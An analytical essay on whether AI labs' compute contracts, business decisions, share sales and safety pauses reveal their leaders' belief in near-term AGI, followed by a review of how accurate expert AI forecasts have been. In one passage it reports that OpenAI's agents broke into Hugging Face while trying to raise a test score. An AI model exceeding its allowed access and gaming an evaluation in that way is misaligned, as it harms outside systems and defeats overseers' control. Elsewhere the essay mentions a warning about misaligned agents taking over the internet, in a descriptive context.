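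Contracts are stronger evidence than plans. The research firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's disclosed deals will cost $614 billion by 2030 if they all go ahead as planned, with a peak of $184 billion in 2031 (reported in 杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The biggest are with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and they typically last five to eight years. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts in total. For $688 billion of that, no public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel.

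Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta mostly build data centres themselves, so the comparable figure for them is capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment. Fitzgerald tracks their own forecasts for 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
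| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald expects the total to reach about $1 trillion in 2027. Google has also committed to $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in leases and other obligations that haven't started. All this is straining even very rich companies. After capital spending, the four companies had $62 billion left from their operations over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

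Adding these totals to those of the labs would count some spending twice. When Anthropic promises Amazon $110 billion and Amazon builds data centres to serve Anthropic, the two figures partly cover the same machines.

### How much revenue the companies need, and when

Anthropic's $447.5 billion for compute up to 2030 averages about $105 billion a year. Parekh calculates that compute cost Anthropic 48 cents for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. To keep that ratio, Anthropic needs revenue to average about $220 billion a year over the period, a little more than three times the annual rate of $68 billion it reached between July and September.

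Three more quarters of 47% growth would almost get it there by the middle of 2027. Anthropic expects growth to slow, but if revenue only doubled each year, it would still pass $220 billion in 2028. The company also has time to adjust, since its cash, short-term investments and available credit total $146.6 billion by Nolan's count, about twice the commitments due in the next year. These are minimum figures, because the payments rise over time and Anthropic will surely sign more contracts. But Anthropic could meet them by being an extremely successful software company, without building AGI.

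OpenAI's plan is more demanding. Stan reports that it projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, against roughly $36 billion in 2026, or growth of about 77% a year for four years. It expects to burn $278 billion of cash along the way. But $350 billion would be modest for a company that had possessed AGI for several years. OpenAI's president has suggested that the AGI era may have begun, but the company's financial plan looks more like the slow spread of AI through the economy that Amodei describes, or like ordinary business.

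The four big technology companies' annual costs can be roughly estimated from how long their equipment and data centres last. About 65% of Google's recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking, which last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If the four companies together split $730 billion the same way in 2026, and the data centres last 20 years, what they buy that year will lose about $92 billion of value annually. If they spent the same amount every year, the annual cost would reach about $550 billion by 2031, before any electricity, wages or profit. The cost will be higher if spending keeps rising. The AI share will be somewhat lower than the total, because not all of Amazon's spending is for AI.

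Half a trillion dollars a year is a lot of revenue to add in five years. Still, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, believes its cloud business alone can reach $1 trillion of revenue in five to ten years. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon's nor Google's executives mentioned superintelligence when they discussed their October results.

### Demand, rivalry and other people's money

Ordinary demand could explain most of the spending so far. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and that figure has since fallen to 48 cents because revenue grew faster than compute spending. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, which on Amodei's own theory of profit suggests that it had bought too little compute. In the third quarter it had to rent more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term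 compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. After that, even a manager with no opinion about AGI would have signed more long contracts.

*Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes the same pattern of strong cloud growth and rising investment at Google and Microsoft. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in February, it also said it needed compute to meet demand (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

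But Anthropic's customers haven't made matching promises. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic is betting that they will stay and buy much more, and that bet is easier to accept if you believe AI is improving rapidly.

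Spending driven by rivalry is harder to distinguish from spending driven by belief in the leaders' dates. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". This gives it a reason to reserve capacity before it is sure of needing any. If each company buys because the others are buying, the industry can build far more than any of its leaders thinks sensible.

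Amodei told Patel that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* says this was probably aimed at OpenAI, which had announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts of compute while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten. If Amodei was right, OpenAI's larger orders are poor evidence of what it believes about AGI. But he had an obvious interest in making a competitor look reckless. By mid-November Anthropic had almost caught up. AIStockWire's list showed $671.5 billion of signed contracts for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI.

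The labs are also spending a great deal of other people's money. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) contrasts what Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed but not yet started. Other companies own the machines and borrow to pay for them, relying on the rent Anthropic has promised. Forlini lists up to $77 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon, all of which supply Anthropic. Nvidia and Amazon, which supply OpenAI, together put up $80 billion of the money it raised in February.

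Stan explains that because partners finance much of the construction, OpenAI's planned compute bill could rise while its expected cash burn fell. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle, for example, has raised the money for its part. If demand disappoints, these partners and their lenders will bear much of the loss. The labs therefore need less confidence in AGI to sign these deals than if they were paying for everything themselves, though the founders' own shares could still become worthless.

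### Believing in the date and being right about it

The spending makes it very hard to argue that lab leaders privately expect AI progress to stall, because someone who expected that would not promise suppliers more than $400 billion with no easy way out. It is much weaker evidence that they believe AGI will arrive by 2028 or 2029. Suppose a leader who believes in that date would sign contracts on this scale with probability 0.8, and one who merely expects AI products to sell well would sign them with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the contracts would raise a listener's probability that the leader believes in the date from 50% to 57%. The 0.8 and 0.6 are invented, but demand explains the contracts so well that the second can't be far below the first.

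Anthropic's restraint is similarly weak evidence against Amodei. He said in February that he was buying for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and commitments of about $105 billion a year fit that. His explanation would be less credible if Anthropic had bought much less than it could afford, and the short-term rentals do suggest that it underestimated demand. But it missed by one quarter's growth and then signed hundreds of billions of dollars of new contracts, which isn't how a company would behave if it expected slow progress.

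The spending adds little evidence about whether the leaders' dates are accurate beyond what their statements already gave. The purchases are bets on revenue, which can grow enormously without AGI and can lag behind it. They also aren't independent of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in contracts that AIStockWire counts, and all of Oracle's $300 billion comes from OpenAI. When Oracle borrows to build data centres, it is mostly risking its own money on OpenAI's forecast. Oracle's lenders presumably checked whether OpenAI could pay, but that check wouldn't show when AGI will arrive.

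Spending does affect the date, however, because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress. A data centre that Amazon builds to sell cloud services can also be used to train a better model, whatever Jassy thinks about superintelligence. Forecasters should therefore count the construction as a cause of faster progress, and move their dates later if the money runs out.

AI companies' orders for 2029 will be a better test of their belief in AGI. Amodei's figures imply spending of $3–4.5 trillion that year, which ordinary sales of AI products would struggle to pay for. Nobody has yet signed for anything close to that amount, and data centres take so long to build that companies would have to place the orders in 2027 or 2028. If they sign firm contracts on that scale, mostly at their own risk and before the revenue arrives, the spending will be much harder to explain without a belief in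 AGI.

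## Whether other company decisions match the stated dates

Ordinary demand for AI can explain most of the labs' spending on compute and many of their other decisions. A decision helps show when a company expects AGI only if it would pay off under one date and not under another. A product that earns back its cost in a year is worth building whether AGI is three years away or fifteen, but one that takes eight years is a poor bet for a company that expects AGI to upend its market in three.

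| Decision | A firm that expects AGI within three years | A firm that expects it in fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Sells whatever brings in money quickly | Also builds businesses that take a decade to mature |
| Hiring and pay | Pays heavily for researchers now and trains few beginners | Trains beginners and expects them to stay |
| Research goals | Sets near deadlines for automating its own research | Automates whatever saves staff time |
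| Contracts | Bargains hard over what happens after AGI | Gives those terms away cheaply |
| Leaders' and staff's own money | Keep their shares and give to charity soon | Sell steadily and give over a lifetime |
| Safety | Gives up speed and sales now in order to prepare | Leaves most of the preparation for later |

These are caricatures, since no real company is certain of its date or free to act on it alone.

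### Advertising, apps and business tools

In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI, but by February 2026 the company was testing adverts in ChatGPT. It had also launched Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated videos. Critics asked why a company close to AGI would bother with either. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, cites one of these complaints. It took the labs' priorities as weak evidence that automated AI research would take off much later than in that scenario. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, FutureSearch argued that only Anthropic was concentrating on speeding up its own research, while OpenAI, xAI and Meta put consumer products first.

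That argument has become much weaker, at least for OpenAI. Its researchers now rely heavily on AI agents, so the company was evidently able to sell adverts and automate its research at the same time.

Altman replied to the complaints about Sora that OpenAI needed the money, and that almost all its research effort still went into AGI. Amodei gave Patel a fuller version of this argument in *We are near the end of the exponential*. A lab that used all its compute for training and served no customers would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or buy compute for the following year. By the same argument, adverts would make sense for OpenAI whenever it expected AGI to arrive, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing.

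Anthropic's focus on business customers isn't much evidence either. Amodei prefers them because their spending is steadier than consumers' and the margins are better, which leaves more room for error when buying compute. Coding tools are slightly better evidence, since a lab can also use them to build its next model, and Amodei told Patel that removing the obstacles to this was one of Anthropic's biggest priorities. But coding tools sell extremely well, so a company would build them even if it didn't care about using them this way.

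Slow products would be more informative. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion in shares for io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Hardware takes years to design and longer to become a habit, so this is mild evidence that someone at OpenAI expects an ordinary consumer market to exist well after 2028. (Or they think people will want something to talk to AGI with.)

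### Hiring and pay

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The price of compute explains such offers about as well as a bet on a short, decisive race does. Anthropic owes its suppliers $69.8 billion over twelve months. A researcher who got 1% more out of that compute would be worth about $700 million a year to the company, regardless of when AGI arrives.

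Headcount is also hard to interpret. In January 2026 Altman said OpenAI would dramatically slow its hiring because AI let it do more with fewer people. Two months later the Financial Times reported that the company planned to nearly double its staff, to about 8,000, by the end of the year. Even a firm that expected AGI in 2028 might hire thousands of salespeople, because a salesperson can earn back a salary within months. The better test would be whether labs still hire beginners who need several years to become useful, but companies don't publish that.

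### OpenAI's automated researcher

In autumn 2025 OpenAI publicly set itself deadlines of September 2026 for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI says it has met the first, defining an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that its agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. But in October the agents failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so they still need a lot of supervision.

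A company that expected AGI in fifteen years might well have set the first goal, because good research agents already save its staff time. It would have been much less likely to set the second, because journalists could hold it to the date. The deadline is only a statement, but OpenAI is also spending heavily on the work and has met one interim deadline. Among the labs' ordinary business decisions, this commitment is probably the best evidence that leaders believe in early dates.

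However, OpenAI's plan is evidence of an early date for an AI researcher that works under human supervision, which is less than AGI. OpenAI doesn't plan to have one until 2028, which is somewhat more cautious than the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This may be because OpenAI chose the deadline a year before METR measured the doubled pace at Anthropic. It may also have picked a date it expected to beat.

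### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed:

- **2019:** OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract.
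- **2023:** The companies agreed that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information revealed this in December 2024.
- **October 2025:** If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
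- **April 2026:** The companies dropped the condition.

Under the April terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder agrees with Willison that these terms ended the AGI clause.

The October 2025 terms would have ended the revenue share once the panel verified AGI. Giving up that clause would cost OpenAI two more years of payments if AGI arrived by the end of 2028, but nothing extra if it arrived in 2040. OpenAI's agreement to the change is therefore slight evidence against the idea that its leaders expected AGI very soon. But the panel might not have verified AGI, the cap limits what OpenAI can lose, and OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider in return. Microsoft had good reason to remove the clause whenever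 it expected AGI, since the clause made a licence worth billions depend on the meaning of "AGI".

The change matters more for interpreting what OpenAI has said since. Before April, declaring AGI would have triggered a panel review and put Microsoft's rights at stake. When Brockman told reporters in September that it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, his remark had no such consequences. A claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI now has fewer consequences than it would have had a year ago, so it is weaker evidence that the company believes it.

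### Share sales and giving pledges

In October 2025 OpenAI allowed current and former staff to sell more than $10 billion of shares, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, and they sold $6.6 billion. The sale could reflect a lack of faith, because they sold so much, or confidence, because they could have sold more.

Neither reading is safe, because believers should sell too. An employee with all her savings in company shares might think there is a 30% chance that AGI will multiply the price by ten and a 70% chance that the price will halve. On average, she expects the shares to be worth 3.35 times as much. If each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, she should still sell 48% of them. A colleague in the same position who gives AGI a 15% chance should sell 79%. Their beliefs affect how much they should sell, but outsiders rarely learn what fraction of their wealth people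 have sold. And someone who expects AGI to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, has a reason to sell everything and spend the money.

Giving pledges are even weaker evidence unless they come with a deadline. Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, promising to give away most of his wealth, but signatories can keep that promise in their wills. Critics have argued that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, should spend its assets quickly if it expects AGI soon. How quickly it spends them isn't a fair test of Altman's beliefs, though, because he is one of eight board members, and the others have said little about when they expect AGI.

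### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several other steps. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens in recent months. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it limited the internal use of one model until it had done more testing. It won't use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it.

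A firm that expected AGI in fifteen years would have little reason to do all this because of AGI. It might do some of it for other reasons, such as protecting its models from hackers, pleasing regulators or attracting staff. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's responsible practices have helped it recruit, and that he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over.

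*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the next model will raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. At the third quarter's revenue of $17 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $800 million. Anthropic can easily afford that, but it is a lot to spend just for show.

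Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is a noisy measure of investors' views, but if they like safety announcements, a leader who didn't expect AGI soon might make them too. The company had also already raised $81 billion by going public eleven days earlier, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

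One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Amodei says that independent evaluators have begun working inside the company, so outsiders may eventually be able to check.

In an earlier objection, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A law that slows every company could suit the one in front. But Anthropic's own delay is better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than his call for legislation, because a company that slows down alone gives up its lead.

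It is also better evidence than OpenAI's pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that a security breach forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a test. Almost any company would stop and check after that, whatever it thought about AGI.

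### Whether the preparation is too small for the date

The same steps look tiny beside Amodei's own warnings. In September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Forecasters have since estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would buy:

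| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
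| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The first three estimates are medians from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* by Lifland (2026), who thinks the first is slightly too low. The others are from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, for which Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately. The delays are short because research doesn't stop. Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, and during a waiting period its researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait, which Amodei wants as a legal minimum, would delay ASI by about four months.

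Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei did call the wait an experiment and a "first small step". But Anthropic had predicted, as Patel reminded him in February, that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners would exist by late 2026 or early 2027, which leaves little time for a second step. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in September that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

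This is a good criticism of Anthropic's safety policy but weak evidence that Amodei doesn't believe his date. Lifland's dates are about as early as Amodei's. They disagree about how hard it is to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, while Amodei thinks the right choices can do it without stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Someone could agree with that and still think Amodei sincerely expects AGI within a few years.

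The estimates are also a poor test of sincerity, because they measure how long a delay would postpone dangerous AI, not how much money Anthropic would lose. A delay that postpones dangerous AI by three days may still cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and its leaders' willingness to accept that loss would show whether they mean what they say.

Suppose leaders who expect AGI within three years have a 40% chance of taking steps like Anthropic's, compared with 15% for leaders who don't. If a listener starts out 50% confident that the leaders expect AGI that soon, seeing the steps raises this to 73%. Now suppose leaders who expect AGI that soon have a 10% chance of halting all their research for a year, even if no other company does, compared with 1% for the others. Starting again from 50%, seeing no halt lowers the listener's confidence only to 48%, because a halt was unlikely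 either way. All four inputs are guesses, but the lack of a halt will be weak evidence as long as even leaders who expect AGI soon would rarely halt alone.

### Why believers don't simply stop

This is partly because they aren't sure of their dates. Amodei gave only about even odds to his window of one to three years, and 90% to ten years, so Anthropic has to plan for a real chance that it will still need customers in 2030.

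People within a company also disagree about how fast to go. Kahn reports that OpenAI published its progress on automating research while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was hoping for a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI down. A company's conduct is a compromise between such people and colleagues who want to go faster, so it may not match anyone's timeline exactly.

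The employees' statement also describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% when a competitor does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. This argument depends heavily on Anthropic being right that it is the safer builder, which is convenient for Anthropic to believe. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company's talk of a coordinated pause was a genuine call to slow down.

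These replies are plausible, but if a sincere believer would sell adverts, hire thousands of people and keep training models just as a sceptic would, critics can't use those decisions to show that the leaders are pretending. The leaders' defenders can't use rapid growth and huge salaries as proof of conviction either. Most product launches, pay packages and share sales fit any timeline, and the end of the AGI clause roughly does too.

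OpenAI's push to automate its own research and Anthropic's decision to slow down on its own are better evidence of what leaders believe, because a company that expected AGI in fifteen years would have much less reason to do either. Anthropic faces a stronger test soon, because Amodei says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Waiting longer while OpenAI and Google kept training would be a bigger sacrifice than the first six weeks, and much harder to dismiss as publicity.

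## What technical expertise adds to a forecast

A lab's contracts and safety measures are evidence of what its leaders believe, but judging whether those beliefs are right takes some understanding of how AI works, which researchers have and most other forecasters lack. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts direct knowledge of technical progress as the strength of expert surveys. This knowledge helps a great deal with some parts of an AGI forecast but hardly at all with others.

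### What researchers know

Researchers are well placed to interpret benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's scores about a year ahead. One benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Some people predicted scores above 1.82, which is roughly the maximum. Someone who had worked on such problems would have been more likely to notice that limit. They would also know that RE-Bench is much tidier than real research, so a model could beat the experts on it and still be unable to run a research project.

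Technical knowledge also helps separate obstacles that need a new idea from those that only need more compute. In April 2022 Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model that worked much like OpenAI's GPT-3 but used more compute. Forecasters on Metaculus then moved their AGI dates much earlier. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on AI forecasts, Alexander thinks the paper only confirmed what people already suspected. A researcher who had trusted the earlier evidence on scaling could have shortened their forecast two years sooner.

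Researchers may also know which methods are about to work. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Anyone who understood why training on checkable answers worked had good reason to expect more progress in mathematics and coding.

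### What their work doesn't train

When AGI arrives also depends on things that few AI researchers study. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought a slower fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most. So by their own account, a good forecast has to predict chip prices and investors' budgets as well as algorithms.

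The 421 forecasters in the Epoch review, most of whom had worked or studied in AI, were poor at predicting adoption. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure would still have led them to forecast only about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

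Doing AI research doesn't teach people to give calibrated probabilities either. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 participants because their probabilities fell over time, and an event can't be less likely to have happened by 2040 than by 2030. Some of these participants probably misread the question. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so many of the dates in the survey may be first attempts at an estimate.

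### When expert intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition is worth trusting. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that the environment has to be regular enough for the signs an expert sees now to reliably predict what happens later, and that the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet these conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

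Forecasts of next year's AI results come fairly close to meeting the conditions for reliable expert judgment. Scores on many benchmarks follow steady trends, experiments often produce results within days, and everyone can see the new scores a year later. Researchers mainly lack practice at forecasting. The median respondent to a 2023 survey of AI researchers had worked in their area of AI for five years, so even one who wrote down a forecast every January would have checked only about five.

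The survey that Epoch AI reviewed is a reasonable test, because 73% of its forecasters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
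| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, which is impressive given that the FrontierMath score rose twentyfold in the year. LEAP's experts, who include economists and policy researchers, did much worse on a hard programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecasts as 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. (The problems change, so later scores could be lower.)

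Forecasting AGI fails both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. AGI has never arrived, so nobody has learned which signs come before it, and forecasters will get feedback only once. The environment may also stop being regular if AI takes over more of the research. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals can be skilled at the short-term part of a job and unskilled at the long-term part, without noticing where their skill ends.

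Accurate one-year forecasts are also weak evidence that someone's AGI date is better. In the survey above, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply about AGI. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose AGI dates differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to AGI than Lifland does.

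A researcher's AGI forecast can still have value. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a researcher can instead publish a forecasting model whose assumptions other people can check. But a famous researcher's hunch about AI in 2035 deserves much less trust than the same person's hunch about the AI models coming out next summer.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped identify the first superforecasters. From the 1980s until 2003 he collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically estimated the probabilities that something, such as a country's growth rate or political freedom, would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock compared their accuracy with that of simple statistical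 rules, undergraduates and experts answering outside their speciality.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that experts easily beat undergraduates at forecasting, but specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat them all. Experts who explained the world through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

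In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt AI researchers, but also explain why it may not apply to them. Individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and AI researchers could use similar trends in their forecasts. Unlike political scientists predicting when a government will fall, AI researchers also have some control over the outcome, because they may be choosing what to build next year.

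Anyone with a spreadsheet can extrapolate regular trends, which weakens the argument based on them. Tetlock's experts forecast less accurately than simple rules because they had reasons to expect a different outcome, and AI experts have such reasons too. According to Epoch AI, one likely cause of the low Cybench forecasts was that people stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Expertise is more useful for judging which trend matters and when it will stop holding.

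Tetlock's result probably applies to forecasts that put AGI decades away, because those depend on investment, regulation and perhaps war, the sort of thing his experts were bad at predicting. It is much less relevant to a claim such as "this training method will work on longer tasks by next year".

### How researchers' milestone forecasts have fared

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then, and judged that it had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if all their timelines had been 1.5 times shorter (0.29) or longer (0.27).

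This looks good, but someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would have scored about 0.21 too. Splitting the score into parts, using the probabilities in Levermore's table, shows why:

0.215 (uncertainty) + 0.018 (calibration error) − 0.021 (discrimination) = 0.212

The researchers were about right on how many milestones AI would reach but showed little ability to tell which ones. However, Levermore's method hides some of their skill, because he rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. When he shuffled the dates randomly among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about the order.

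Other graders would change some of his verdicts. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* had independently found the researchers well calibrated, but planned to count speech transcription as a failure. The commenter also reported that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, objected to counting Python code and the sorting of long lists as successes, arguing that the questions required a particular kind of neural network. Without those three, AI had reached seven milestones, which is still not far from nine.

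The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. Alexander compares the median dates from both surveys with his own estimates of when AI first managed each task:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sorting unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
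| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| A good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The first three rows show researchers in 2022 giving future dates for things AI could already do. Perhaps they assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about tasks AI had mastered, or perhaps they held AI to a stricter standard. For example, the poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals but hadn't won the World Series. Alexander answers this with five milestones that he says ChatGPT reached. Respondents had put those milestones between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT came out within four months of the survey's close.

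80,000 Hours says that researchers in the 2022 survey expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and that a year later they expected it around 2025. Alexander's table already gives 2025 for the 2022 survey, possibly because he uses the median answer, while Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability curves. 80,000 Hours is also more cautious about when AI met the condition, and suggests 2023 or 2024. By either account, the 2022 forecast was too late.

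Alexander suspects that many people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year is, which could explain why researchers got worse at this as the field advanced. If researchers did only that, their dates would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, but if they had firm views and learned nothing new, the dates wouldn't have moved. The median slip was three years, so the 2016 respondents may have been partly lucky that AI reached the medium-hard tasks about when they said.

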